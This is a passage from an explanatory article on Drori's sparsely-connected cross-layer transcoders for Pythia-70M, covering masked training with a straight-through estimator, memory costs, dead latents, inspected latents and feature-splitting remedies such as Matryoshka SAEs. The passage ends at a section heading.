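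The masked pass computes latent activations one layer at a time. The dictionaries in the first layer read only $x_0$. For each later layer, the activations of all earlier layers also enter the equation. Once every latent has an activation, the decoders use these activations to reconstruct all the attention and MLP outputs.

All latents in an ordinary dictionary read the same vector, but in the masked pass each latent has its own row in the masks, so two latents in the same dictionary usually read different approximations of the stream. For example, one might receive contributions from latents for "university" and "faculty", and the other only from a latent for line breaks. The mask has to act on virtual weights because deleting an upstream latent from the stream would remove its contribution to every downstream latent.

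The masked pass must go layer by layer, which rules out some kinds of dictionary. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), for instance, describes a CLT that pools the pre-activations of all layers and keeps the largest overall, so some layers can have more active latents than others. The masked pass can't select latents this way, because computing a downstream pre-activation requires first determining which upstream latents are active.

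### Connections that run through attention

An attention SAE reads the attention layer's output, and upstream contributions reach that output only through the heads. With the attention patterns and layernorm scales frozen, each head $h$ has its own virtual weight $V_{hij}$ from an upstream latent $j$ to a latent $i$ in the attention SAE. The pre-activation of latent $i$ at position $q$, apart from the part that comes from $x_0$, is then

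$$\tilde h_{q,i} = \sum_u \sum_{j} M^{ud}_{ij} \sum_{h,k} p_{hqk}\,s_k\,V^{ud}_{hij}\,\tilde a^{u}_{k,j}$$

where $p_{hqk}$ is the weight with which head $h$ at position $q$ attends to position $k$, and $s_k$ is the factor by which layernorm multiplies the stream at position $k$. (Drori's appendix takes this factor from position $q$. That looks like a slip, since layernorm rescales each position before the heads read it.)

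Suppose latent $j$ has activation 2 at some earlier position and the layernorm factor there is 1. One head attends to that position with weight 0.7 and has a virtual weight of 0.5, and a second has weights of 0.1 and −0.3 respectively. The first contributes 0.7 and the second −0.06, for a total of 0.64. If the mask entry for the pair of latents is 0, both contributions become 0. Drori estimates memory use by counting one mask entry per pair of latents, so each entry presumably turns the connection on or off for all heads together.

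Having few connections restricts these latents less than it might seem, because the mask limits which features a latent can read but not the positions it can read them from. At position 200, an attention latent with ten connections can receive up to 2,000 contributions, ten from each position so far, weighted by the attention pattern. The original model computes that pattern from its full residual stream.

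### What stays dense or borrowed

The masked pass takes only attention patterns and layernorm scales from the original model while it runs. Drori therefore calls it almost a standalone model, and describes the unsparsified attention patterns as a deficiency of the approach.

The term $W^{d}_{\text{enc}}\,x_0$ is also dense. Drori says an SAE would ideally break the token embedding $x_0$ into latents, whose connections could then be masked like any others. For simplicity, Drori left $x_0$ whole, so every downstream latent gets a direct, unmasked contribution from it. C doesn't count this contribution.

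The omission does little harm to the readability of CLT latents. In Pythia the residual stream starts as the token embedding alone, so the omitted term has one fixed value for each token in the vocabulary, up to the layernorm scale. It can therefore be shown as a list of tokens that push the latent up or down. But because of the omission, C can understate what a latent depends on. For example, a latent that responds to "old", "former" and "young" could recognise all three words from the embedding with no connections. The term is harder to read in the attention SAEs because it mixes the embeddings of all the tokens the heads attend to.

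The masked pass also drops the reconstruction errors of the upstream dictionaries, so its activations differ from the vanilla ones even when every mask entry is 1. The second layer's dictionaries work from the first layer's imperfect reconstructions and add their own errors, so the discrepancy grows with depth. Anthropic's attribution graphs prevent this by including error constants, but these are different for each prompt and nobody can interpret them. The masked pass leaves them out and is less accurate as a result.

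### Training a mask that is either open or closed

Gradient descent needs to know how the loss changes when a parameter changes slightly. A mask entry is 0 or 1, so a slight change is impossible. Drori therefore keeps a table of ordinary real-valued parameters $\theta$, one for each mask entry, and derives the mask from it in two steps:

$$M_{\text{soft}} = \text{sigmoid}(\theta), \qquad M = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } M_{\text{soft}} > 0.5\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

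The sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the threshold turns the result into a decision. The threshold still blocks training, because the derivative of a step is zero everywhere except at the jump. To get round this, the forward pass uses

$$(M - M_{\text{soft}})\text{.detach()} + M_{\text{soft}}$$

where "detach" tells the software to treat the bracket as a constant when it computes gradients. The two copies of $M_{\text{soft}}$ cancel in the forward pass, which leaves exactly $M$. In the backward pass the constant drops out, and the gradient reaches $\theta$ as though the model had used $M_{\text{soft}}$ all along.

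This is a straight-through estimator. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, trace it to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. Its gradient is biased because it describes a smooth function that the network doesn't compute. They note that the gradient has the right sign for a single layer of neurons, but isn't guaranteed to when it passes back through more layers. In Drori's setup, an early mask affects the loss through many later masks, so its gradient may have the wrong sign.

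The evidence for the estimator is that it tends to work. Bengio and colleagues used it to train gates that switched 2,000 hidden units of a digit classifier on and off, with each gate open about 10 per cent of the time. The classifier's test error was 1.39 per cent, the lowest among the four kinds of gate and three baselines they compared. The estimator did better when they left out the sigmoid's derivative, which Drori's version includes. That derivative is $M_{\text{soft}}(1-M_{\text{soft}})$, which is 0.25 at the threshold and about 0.01 when the soft value is 0.01. Under plain gradient descent, a closed connection with that soft value moves about 25 times more slowly than one near the threshold. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each parameter's steps, would offset much of this difference.

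Other researchers had already used learned masks to find circuits for one task at a time. Some mask the parts of a model. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, for example, optimises a binary mask over SAE latents, which identifies the latents a task needs but not the connections between them. Others mask the connections. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) masks those between a model's own components, and *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) masks both connections and individual weights, using a straight-through estimator and a penalty on the number kept. All of these methods select from a fixed model and fixed features. Drori instead learns one mask for all text, and the features change along with the mask.

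*fmxcoders* (Demou, Koromilas and colleagues, 2026) also trains masked dictionaries, but with nearly the opposite aim to Drori's. Its mask hides the activations of randomly chosen layers during training so that each latent learns to draw on more layers.

### Four losses

Every training step runs both passes, and the loss is a weighted sum of four terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha_{\text{recons}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{recons}} + \tilde\alpha_{\text{recons}}\tilde{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{recons}} + \alpha_{\text{faithful}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithful}} + \alpha_{\text{mask}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}$$

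Two of the loss terms follow directly from the goal. $\tilde{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{recons}}$ is the reconstruction loss of the masked pass, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}$ is an L1 penalty on the mask. Since mask entries are 0 or 1, the penalty is proportional to the number of open connections. With only these two terms, training would optimize the dictionaries and masks to reconstruct the model's activations from as few connections as possible.

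One of Drori's two reasons for adding the others is stability. Early in training the first layers' dictionaries are bad, so in the masked pass the later layers would receive nearly useless inputs and learn little from them. The vanilla reconstruction loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{recons}}$ lets every dictionary learn from real activations at the same time. Kaneko and colleagues' sparse-to-sparse method instead deals with compounding errors by training one layer at a time, always starting from the model's real activations, with the next layer's dictionary held fixed as the target. This keeps errors from building up during training, but they still build up when the researchers replace all the layers at once to steer the model.

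The other reason is that the masked pass is in effect a new network, which could produce the same activations as the original using different features and a different mechanism. The vanilla pass has less freedom to do this, because each dictionary reads the original's activations directly and has only one hidden layer to compute with. The faithfulness loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithful}}$ ties the masked pass to the vanilla pass, so that a connection in the masked pass should correspond to an influence in the vanilla pass.

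Drori weighted the two reconstruction losses at 1 and the faithfulness loss at 0.2, and varied the mask penalty from 0 to 0.01 to get dictionaries with more or fewer connections. The faithfulness loss can make the masked pass at most as faithful as the vanilla dictionaries. If a CLT collapses seven steps of the original model into one, the loss does not restore the other six.

The mask penalty depends only on $\theta$, so it pushes connections closed and changes the encoder and decoder vectors only indirectly. With fewer connections, the masked pass reconstructs badly, and its reconstruction loss then moves the vectors toward features that do well with the connections that remain. Splitting "old" into forty narrow latents therefore raises this loss only once the penalty has closed some of the forty connections and the downstream latent starts to miss cases.

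### One update, worked through

A made-up example with three latents shows what a single update does. Upstream latents A and B feed a downstream latent D. On some token, A has activation 2 and a virtual weight of 0.8 onto D, and B has activation 3 and a virtual weight of 0.1. In the vanilla pass, D's pre-activation is 2.0, with 1.6 from A, 0.3 from B and 0.1 from reconstruction error. In the masked pass, both connections start open, so D's pre-activation is 1.6 + 0.3 = 1.9.

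To keep the arithmetic short, this example replaces the reconstruction and faithfulness losses with a single term, half the squared distance between D's masked pre-activation and 2.0. The derivative of this term with respect to the pre-activation is $1.9 - 2.0 = -0.1$. The penalty for an open connection is 0.05 and the step size is 10, both far larger than in practice.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to D | 1.6 | 0.3 |
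| Parameter $\theta$ | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Soft mask | 0.731 | 0.510 |
| Mask | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient from the error (−0.1 × contribution) | −0.16 | −0.03 |
| Gradient with the charge added | −0.11 | 0.02 |
| Gradient on $\theta$ (× slope of the sigmoid) | −0.0216 | 0.0050 |
| New $\theta$ | 1.216 | −0.010 |
| New soft mask | 0.771 | 0.4975 |
| New mask | 1 | 0 |

A contributes enough to outweigh its penalty, so its soft value rises and its connection stays open. B's gradient is slightly positive, so its soft value drops below 0.5 and its connection closes. After that, B contributes nothing to D on any text.

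In this case the update was a mistake. Without B, D's pre-activation is 1.6, and the error term rises from 0.005 to 0.08. This increase of 0.075 is larger than the 0.05 penalty it removes. The estimate was an increase of only 0.03, because it was extrapolated from the slope at 1.9, and the slope gets steeper as D moves away from its target. Bengio and colleagues describe this bias.

The next update corrects the mistake. A closed connection still receives a gradient because the estimator passes it through the threshold. The derivative of the error is now −0.4, so the gradient for B's entry is $-0.4 \times 0.3 + 0.05 = -0.07$. Its parameter rises to about 0.165, and the connection opens again. Connections near the threshold can keep switching between open and closed for some time, although averaging over many tokens and taking smaller steps reduce this.

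Meanwhile, the dictionaries are also being trained. If D's encoder vector turns towards A's decoder vector until their virtual weight is 1.0 instead of 0.8, A alone supplies 2.0 and B's connection can stay closed permanently. This works only if B is usually active in proportion to A. If the two often occur apart, D's activation will be wrong on those texts, and training to reduce the error will keep favoring reopening B's connection.

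### Which connections the training closes

The gradient on a mask entry is the product of the upstream activation, the virtual weight and the derivative of the loss with respect to D's pre-activation. This product is zero if the upstream latent is off or if TopK doesn't select D, at least as far as the losses depend on D's activation. The penalty for an open connection still applies at every step. If two latents are never active together, only the penalty affects their mask entry, so the connection closes no matter how large the virtual weight is. This explains Drori's statement that training will mask out interference weights of this type. Masking them out this way doesn't require choosing a threshold or collecting co-activation statistics.

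A mask can keep inhibitory connections, but one that works perfectly may not stay open. Suppose a latent reliably switches D off. While D is inactive, no error signal reaches the connection, and the penalty on open connections slowly pushes it closed. Once it closes, D becomes active on texts where it shouldn't be, and the error signal returns and pushes the connection open again. The connection would therefore tend to hover around the threshold, and whether it is open at the end could depend on when training stops. Computing the faithfulness loss on pre-activations would prevent this, because it would give a signal even when D is off.

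For the same reason, a latent's connections can also get stuck closed. If they close so far that TopK never selects the latent in the masked pass, that pass gives no signal to reopen them. The latent can still work normally in the vanilla pass, which applies no mask.

Masks of this kind are also hard to tune. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained masks over neurons and channels in a fixed model, for one small task at a time. They used nearly the same estimator, with a hard step in the forward pass and the slope of a sigmoid in the backward pass. They had so many settings to tune that they ran an automatic search for each combination of model and task, with 32 rounds of eight training runs. The first rounds generally gave poor circuits, and the last rounds gave far better ones. They also tried the main alternative to this straight-through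 estimator, the smooth random approximation of the mask used in Edge Pruning, and it did no better. Drori's problem is larger, because the masks cover every connection in the model and the features change at the same time. Drori varied only the mask penalty, so a weak result is little evidence of how well a tuned run would do.

### Why the masks need so much memory

A mask for two dictionaries of width $F$ has $F^2$ entries, and a model with $L$ layers has on the order of $L^2$ pairs of dictionaries, so the memory for all the masks grows as $O(F^2L^2)$. Doubling both the width and the number of layers multiplies that memory by sixteen.

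By a rough calculation that isn't in Drori's write-up, the masks for six layers with two dictionaries each have 1.1 billion entries. The 12 dictionaries form 66 pairs, and at a width of 4,096 each pair has 16.8 million possible connections. In Pythia, attention and the MLP run in parallel, so the two dictionaries in a layer can't feed each other. Leaving out those six pairs reduces the total to 1.0 billion. The model has 70 million parameters, and the dictionaries have about 82 million. The same calculation for 24 layers with dictionaries of width 32,768 gives 1,128 pairs with 1.07 billion possible connections each, or 1.2 trillion in all.

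Training with Adam, the usual optimiser, requires storing the parameter $\theta$, its gradient and two running averages for each mask entry, which take 16 bytes in total at 32-bit precision. The small model's masks would take about 18 gigabytes, which fits on one large GPU. The larger model's would take about 19 terabytes, the memory of some 240 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. The virtual weights need additional memory for a table of the same size for each pair, with a separate table for each head where attention is involved.

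Although nearly all the mask's entries end up as zeros, training has to keep a soft value for every closed connection in case it reopens. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues had the same problem with sparse model weights. Training got noticeably worse when they kept Adam's running averages for only the most important entries. They also note that GPUs multiply matrices in solid blocks, so zeros scattered through a matrix save hardly any time.

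The number of edge masks between a model's own components also grows quadratically, but on a much smaller scale. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports that Edge Pruning used roughly five times as much memory as a method that masks only the components, and took close to 50 minutes instead of under six. Masking latents instead of connections would save even more in Drori's case, since the small model has only 49,152 latents. But masking a latent removes it for every later latent that reads it, so this approach can't make the connections sparse.

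### Three ways to save memory

Drori proposes reducing the masks' memory use by considering far fewer connections. Training would start without masks. Partway through, one would record which latents tend to be active together, choose perhaps 1,000 candidate connections for each latent, and learn soft mask values only for those. All other connections would be permanently closed. Drori gives the resulting memory as $O(FL^2)$, which corresponds to 1,000 candidates per latent from each upstream dictionary. With 1,000 candidates per latent in total, it would be $O(FL)$.

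| Mask entries | 6 layers, width 4,096 | 24 layers, width 32,768 |
|---|---|---|
| All possible connections | 1.1 billion | 1.2 trillion |
| 1,000 candidates per latent from each upstream dictionary | 270 million | 37 billion |
| 1,000 candidates per latent in total | 49 million | 1.6 billion |

Only the last row looks comfortably feasible for the larger model. The scheme also loses some of the intended benefit of learning the masks, because the candidates would depend on the features before any mask has acted on them. If training later merged forty narrow latents into one broad latent, the broad one could feed a downstream latent only if it was already on that latent's candidate list.

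For the virtual weights, Drori suggests detaching the upstream activations, which means treating them as constants in the backward pass. Normally the software has to save every virtual weight matrix during the forward pass, because it needs them to compute the loss gradients for the upstream activations. Without those gradients, it can compute one matrix at a time and discard it, which reduces the memory from $O(L^2F^2)$ to $O(F^2)$. The gradient on the mask still involves the virtual weights, so the software would have to compute each matrix again in the backward pass. Detaching also weakens the training signal, because the masked errors downstream would no longer train an upstream latent's encoder, which determines when the latent is active. The latent's decoder vector would still adapt to the downstream latents that read it, since it is part of the virtual weight.

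In a comment under the original post, Drori proposed a way to avoid computing most of the virtual weights. On any token, only the $K$ active latents of an upstream dictionary contribute anything. If one also uses the vanilla pass to determine which $K$ downstream latents will be active, each token needs only $K^2$ virtual weights for each pair of dictionaries, or 256 when $K$ is 16, and a batch of $B$ tokens needs $BK^2$. But the masked pass then depends on the vanilla pass to choose its latents, and therefore on the original model's activations, so, as Drori notes, it is no longer a standalone replacement model.

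Drori's compromise is to take the $100K$ downstream latents with the highest vanilla pre-activations, compute their masked pre-activations, and let TopK choose among them. This needs $100BK^2$ virtual weights for a batch of $B$ tokens, which Drori calls still small, but whether it is small depends on $B$. With $K=16$, each token needs 25,600 weights, while the full matrix for a pair of dictionaries of width 4,096 has 16.8 million. Beyond about 655 tokens in a batch, the compromise would therefore use more memory than the full matrix. At a width of 32,768 the break-even point is about 42,000 tokens, so the method would help most with wide dictionaries that are otherwise impractical. It reduces only the memory for virtual weights, though, and the masks would still need a list of candidates.

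## What masked dictionaries learned in a small language model

Drori tried the method on the six-layer Pythia-70M. According to *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, each dictionary had 4,096 latents, eight times the 512 dimensions of the residual stream, and was trained on 200 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. That is a short run compared with the billion tokens Kaneko and colleagues used for their sparse-to-sparse dictionaries.

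Six runs used different mask penalties: 0, 0.00003, 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.001 and 0.01. The penalty doesn't fix C, so Drori measured it after each run as the median number of connections per live latent. A latent is live if it is active in the masked pass on at least one of about a million evaluation tokens. If C is 100, half the live latents have at least 100 connections, and some can have far more.

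### Why the error falls, and why it stops falling

Drori measured reconstruction by the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). For an attention or MLP output $y_t$ at token $t$, with reconstruction $\hat y_t$ and average $\bar y$ over all tokens, it is

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_t \|y_t - \hat y_t\|^2}{\sum_t \|y_t - \bar y\|^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction has an FVU of 0, and always predicting the average gives an FVU of 1. Some outputs are harder to reconstruct than others, so Drori also computed an excess FVU by subtracting the FVU of a standard SAE or CLT trained with the same number of active latents on the same number of tokens. If the masked pass had an FVU of 0.45 and the standard dictionary 0.30 (invented numbers), the excess would be 0.15. The excess can be low even when the reconstruction is poor, if the standard dictionary is poor too. The standard dictionary was part of the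 problem here, as the FVU stayed high at every value of C and Drori attributes this to the weak baseline.

The error fell as C rose, as expected, because a latent with more connections has more information from which to compute its activation, and training can close any that don't help. The trend shows that training works roughly as intended, but it is only weak support for sparse connections. Stronger support would require the error to stay low when C is very small.

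As more connections were allowed, the excess FVU levelled off above zero, and it stayed there even with every connection allowed, because the masked pass drops the upstream reconstruction error. Suppose a latent in the second layer has a pre-activation of 2.0 in the vanilla pass, with 1.5 from upstream latents and 0.5 from reconstruction error. In the masked pass it gets only 1.5, however many connections are allowed. If a competing latent gets 1.6, TopK may keep the competitor instead. The decoder then adds the wrong vector to the reconstruction, and the mistake passes on to the third layer.

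The first layer should not be affected by this, because its dictionaries take only the token embedding as input, and that is the same in both passes. Any excess there would have to come from training one dictionary for both passes.

One repair would be to add the upstream errors back in, as Marks and colleagues did in 2024 for circuits built from ordinary SAEs. Drori warns that, because an error term has no mask, training could make the errors larger and let downstream latents read information from them without this counting as a connection. Treating the errors as constants in the backward pass would remove the training pressure on upstream dictionaries to enlarge them. Downstream encoders could still learn to read the errors, though, and the masked pass would again depend on the original model's activations.

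### Dead latents

Many latents died during training, meaning that they were never active on the evaluation tokens. Drori gives 12.5 per cent alive as a reference point. At that level, a dictionary has only 512 live latents for a 512-dimensional stream, so its extra width provides no benefit.

The numbering of the latents that Drori inspected gives a rough idea of how many were dead. The first three live latents in the CLT at layer 3 were numbers 7, 17 and 24, counting from zero, so 22 of the first 25 were dead. In the attention SAE at layer 2 they were numbers 0, 3 and 6, so four of the first seven were dead. Both samples are tiny, but they suggest that dead latents were a serious problem and that their share varied between dictionaries.

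Some latents died for reasons unrelated to the masks. About as many died in the vanilla pass as in the standard dictionaries, which suggests a basic fault in the training set-up. But more died in the masked pass, and Drori acknowledges that sparse connections may cause a separate problem. One possible cause is the trap described earlier, in which a latent loses so many connections that TopK never selects it.

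Standard remedies for dead latents include resetting them during training and adding an auxiliary loss, AuxK, that trains them to reconstruct what the live latents miss. Caden Juang, who rewrote much of the code, had already implemented AuxK, but the reported runs didn't use it.

Dead latents also make C harder to interpret. The median excludes all dead latents, including any that died because the masks cut off their input. A latent at layer 2 has 16,384 possible upstream latents, so 100 connections is about 0.6 per cent of them. If only an eighth of the upstream latents were alive, 100 connections would be about 5 per cent of those that could contribute anything.

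### Twelve latents and their inputs

To see whether the connections made sense, Drori inspected the first three live latents in each of four dictionaries from the run with C near 100. Choosing latents in numerical order avoided picking flattering cases. The table shows the texts on which each latent was most active.

| Dictionary | First live latent | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention SAE, layer 2 | Capitalised words after "of" | Tokens after the letter "m" | Countries, states and companies in the news |
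| CLT, layer 2 | Biographies, especially education | Line breaks in lists of categories, and "etc" | Line breaks inside parentheses in code |
| Attention SAE, layer 3 | Two or three of an object | Function definitions | Perhaps repetitions or lists |
| CLT, layer 3 | No pattern found | Tokens after "y", sometimes after "w", "x", "z" or "k" | The second of two classes of objects |

Most of these have a recognisable meaning, though several are fairly shallow patterns of spelling or layout. For each latent, Drori then looked at a few of the upstream latents with the largest virtual weights, and sometimes went back one step further.

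Several connections looked reasonable. The latent for countries and companies in the news had inputs that respond to words such as "business" and "corporation", names of countries, and names of news outlets. The biography latent's strongest inputs looked much like the latent itself, which suggests that the feature was already present and explains little about its origin. The latents one step further back were for "university" and "faculty", and for the openings of encyclopaedia-style descriptions, such as an article that begins by saying Arsenal is a football club. These could plausibly contribute to a feature about where notable people studied.

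Other connections were puzzling. The latent for two or three of an object, as in "three apples", had a strong input from a latent for "multi-", "double-" and "twin-", which is related but belongs to different contexts. The latent for tokens after "y" had a strong input from a latent for tokens after words like "digital", "visual" and "real", with no apparent relation. A top input to the latent for capitalised words after "of" responded specifically to "of the", where the next word is usually not the kind the downstream latent responds to.

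It is hard to know how much these oddities matter. A large virtual weight contributes little on real text if its two latents are rarely active together, and the masks may not have removed such pairs.

The inspection is also weak support for the approach, even where the connections look good. Drori, who built the method, was the only judge and examined twelve latents with no comparison group. More importantly, Drori looked at only a few of the hundred or so inputs that a typical latent had. Masks are supposed to make the complete list of inputs short enough to read, but in this inspection nobody read a complete list of that length and reported on each entry.

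### The latent with 169 inputs

The latent for capitalised words after "of" shows how the lists get so long. It was connected to 169 upstream latents, most of which seemed to respond to "of" in one context or another. Drori concludes that the training "failed to find the single 'of' direction" that this computation needed.

Take the phrase "University of Cambridge". At "Cambridge", attention heads look back to "of" and bring information from that position. The downstream latent needs to know only that the earlier token was "of", but the dictionary has no latent for that. Instead it has one for "of" in names of institutions, perhaps another for "of" in dates, and so on. Write the decoder vector of the $j$th such latent as

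$$d_j = f_{\text{of}} + g_j$$

where $f_{\text{of}}$ is the direction they share and $g_j$ describes the context. If the downstream latent reads along a direction $r$, after the heads' own linear map, each virtual weight is $r\cdot f_{\text{of}} + r\cdot g_j$. The context is irrelevant to this latent, so the second term is near zero and all the weights are about equal. Suppose they are 0.5 and the active "of" latent has activation 2. The contribution is 1.0, whichever of them is active, provided its connection is open.

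So the computation is simple, but the mask makes it look complicated. With 150 equally common "of" latents, closing one connection removes only that connection's penalty and makes the downstream latent fail on 1 in 150 occurrences of "of". A stronger penalty would close the connections for rare contexts first. C would fall, but the latent would then respond to capitalised words after only some uses of "of", which is a worse description of what the model does.

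The limit on active latents discourages training from producing one broad "of" latent. A narrow latent for "of" in names of institutions records both the word and its context in a single activation. A broad "of" latent needs a second latent to record the context, and under TopK that second latent takes a place another latent could have used. The pressure for a low L0 therefore favours splitting "of" into narrow latents. The pressure for a low C favours broad latents, but it had less effect in this run, at least for "of".

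*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes two related distortions that also come from the pressure for few active latents. In feature absorption, a broad latent stops responding to some of the cases it should cover. A latent for female names might not respond to "Lily" because a separate "Lily" latent already covers that name, so anything downstream that needs female names must connect to both. In feature composition, a dictionary learns "red triangle" as one latent instead of learning "red" and "triangle" separately. A downstream latent that needs "red" then has to connect to the latents for every red shape.

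These problems tend to get worse in wider dictionaries. Bussmann and colleagues cite a finding that when an SAE doubles in size, only a third of the latents in the larger one represent new concepts, and the rest represent concepts from the smaller one more sparsely. Drori suggests wider dictionaries as one way to reduce the reconstruction error. They may well do that, but also raise the connection counts.

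### When the broad and the narrow direction both matter

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher whose argument Drori takes up, doubts that a dictionary can in general contain both the broad features and the narrow ones.

Bushnaq imagines a model with a thousand animal features, such as "elephant" and "parrot", that all lie in a space of only fifty dimensions. Fifty attribute directions, such as size and furriness, span the same space. Some of the model's circuits read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants. Others read the size direction, which the model may also use for houses and economies. Both kinds of direction matter to the computation. But each set is already enough to write the whole activation vector in that space:

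$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} c_i f_i = \sum_{k=1}^{50} c'_k f'_k$$

With a dictionary of animals, the elephant circuit has one connection and the size circuit has a thousand. A dictionary of attributes makes the size circuit simple but gives the elephant circuit fifty connections. If one dictionary includes all 1,050 latents at their full activations, the animal latents and the attribute latents each sum to $x$, so the reconstruction is $2x$ instead of $x$.

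Halving every activation fixes the reconstruction but requires many more connections. The elephant circuit now gets about half its input from the elephant latent and half from the fifty attributes, so a mask would have to keep 51 connections. The size circuit would need 1,001. No choice of encoder avoids this, because the quantities the circuits use don't add up to $x$, as the dictionary's activations must.

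Critics replied that if an elephant is just a particular sum of attributes, the model has no separate representation of an elephant, and the attributes are the real units. Bushnaq answered that the circuits for elephant facts still exist and would be very hard to recognise in a graph of attributes. Bushnaq seems to be right about connection counts, because some circuit has a long list of inputs whichever units one calls fundamental. But the elephant example is constructed, and although Bushnaq guesses that real models contain many such cases, nobody has shown that the 169 "of" latents are one of them. Bushnaq proposes finding the circuits in the weights first, then inferring the features from the directions those circuits read and write.

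### Nested dictionaries

Drori's suggested remedy for splitting is the Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls. It puts the latents in order and requires the first few to reconstruct the input on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the whole dictionary. In the version of Bussmann and colleagues, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \big\| x - \big(W_{\text{dec}}^{0:m}\, z_{0:m} + b\big) \big\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

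where $\mathcal{M}$ is a list of sizes, $z_{0:m}$ holds the activations of the first $m$ latents, and the last term is an auxiliary loss of the kind that keeps latents alive. An early latent for female names can't leave "Lily" to a specialised latent, because in the smaller groups that latent is absent.

This can avoid double-counting when features form a hierarchy. The broad "animal" latent can write what all animals have in common, and the "elephant" latent can write only what distinguishes elephants from other animals. A downstream latent that depends on the animal feature then has one connection, and one that depends on the elephant feature has two. Bushnaq's case is harder because the attributes already add up to the complete elephant vector, leaving nothing for an elephant latent to write.

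The evidence that nesting preserves broad features is fairly good. In *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, an earlier write-up, Noa Nabeshima trained small ordinary SAEs on a four-layer language model trained on children's stories. One with 300 latents had a latent for female words, including "she", "girl" and women's names. Nabeshima then looked for that latent in two SAEs with 25,000 latents each, one nested and one ordinary. The nested SAE had a latent whose activations correlated with the original's at 0.98, while the closest match in the ordinary SAE activated only on variants of "she". Like Drori, Nabeshima worries that a researcher studying circuits may have to trace a hundred latents for particular names where a single "name" latent would do.

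*a bunch of matryoshka saes*, a release of trained dictionaries, describes a latent that may be something like the missing "of" latent. It is frequently active in Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, and seems to mark prepositions and subordinating conjunctions, though very noisily. The release also warns of feature hedging, in which a dictionary too narrow to separate correlated features blends them into one latent. The smallest group in a nested dictionary is narrow by design, so its broad latents may blend correlated features in this way.

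Nesting makes reconstruction somewhat worse, because a broad latent and a narrow one use two of the available activations where a split dictionary used one. Nabeshima found that nested SAEs often reconstructed about as well as ordinary ones 0.4 times their size, and took 1.5 times as long to train. Masked dictionaries already have high reconstruction error, and nesting would add to it. These tests measured absorption and how well broad features survive, but they didn't count connections, so how far nesting would shorten the list of 169 is still a guess.

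### Grouping latents after training

The other option is to accept the splitting and group the narrow latents into supernodes by hand, as Anthropic's researchers do. Drori calls this less than ideal but grants that Anthropic has used it successfully. If 150 of the latent's 169 inputs went into one group labelled "of", there would be 20 inputs left to explain, counting the group as one.

A group $G$ contributes $\sum_{j\in G} V_{ij}\,a_j$ to downstream latent $i$. If the virtual weights $V_{ij}$ in the group all equal some value $v_i$, this is $v_i \sum_{j \in G} a_j$, and treating the group as a single latent whose activation is the sum is exact. The "of" latents probably have nearly equal weights to the downstream latent with 169 inputs. But another downstream latent might respond only to "of" in dates, and the same group would be wrong for it. Whether latents can be grouped into a supernode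 therefore depends partly on the downstream latent, which complicates a circuit meant to hold for all text.

Several methods now automate the grouping. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) applies rules that name each latent, for instance after the word on which it is most active, and merge latents that share a name and a role. *ADAG* (2026) groups latents only if they receive similar inputs and have similar effects on the output. This separates latents with the same inputs but opposite effects, which would partly cancel if a researcher steered the latents together. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), a language model forms groups from the 50 most influential latents, assigns the rest in batches, and revises the groups.

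That last method leaves latents ungrouped if they are only weakly related to the prompt or output. This is sensible for a readable picture of one prompt, but in a masked dictionary the weak ungrouped inputs would partly restore the long tail. The methods are also designed for graphs of particular prompts or sets of prompts, so researchers would need to check that a group behaves as one unit across ordinary text before it could stand in for a fixed connection.

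### The comparison that was not run

Drori found the results "vaguely reasonable" and the error curves fine for such narrow dictionaries with so many dead latents, but neither much changed Drori's view of whether the approach can work. Drori doubts that the inspected latents and connections give much more insight than reading the largest virtual weights of standard SAEs, and admits in a footnote that this should have been checked but the write-up was rushed. Drori expects obvious gains in interpretability only for latents with fewer than about 20 connections, far below the median of 100 in the run that supplied the examples.

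The missing comparison would not have taken much more compute, because Drori had already trained standard dictionaries to compute the excess FVU. One could keep only each latent's C largest virtual weights in those dictionaries, run the masked pass, and compare the error with that of the trained masks at the same C. A fairer test would also use co-activation to rank the weights. If the trained masks did much better at 20 connections, that would be evidence that the features had adapted to the limit. If not, the extra training would have achieved little that filtering can't. Judging which connections look sensible would need a similar comparison, preferably by people who don't know which dictionary each example came from.

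Drori published the write-up in June 2025, and no replication or larger run seems to have appeared by December 2026. The closest later work is the sparse-to-sparse method of Kaneko and colleagues, which concentrates the virtual weights without masks in models of up to two billion parameters and in a single run on the seven-billion-parameter Mistral-7B. They report the share of weight that goes to the top five targets and an effective number of targets per latent in the next layer, which equals $n$ when $n$ targets share the weight equally. On Pythia-160M, the model most similar to Drori's, this effective number was 53 for ordinary SAEs, 29 for CLTs and 17 for their method.

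Those figures are surprisingly low. Each dictionary had 12,288 latents in a 768-dimensional stream, so chance overlaps alone should spread the weight over thousands of targets. The ranking of the methods is therefore probably more reliable than the absolute numbers.

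## Penalising how strongly latents respond to one another

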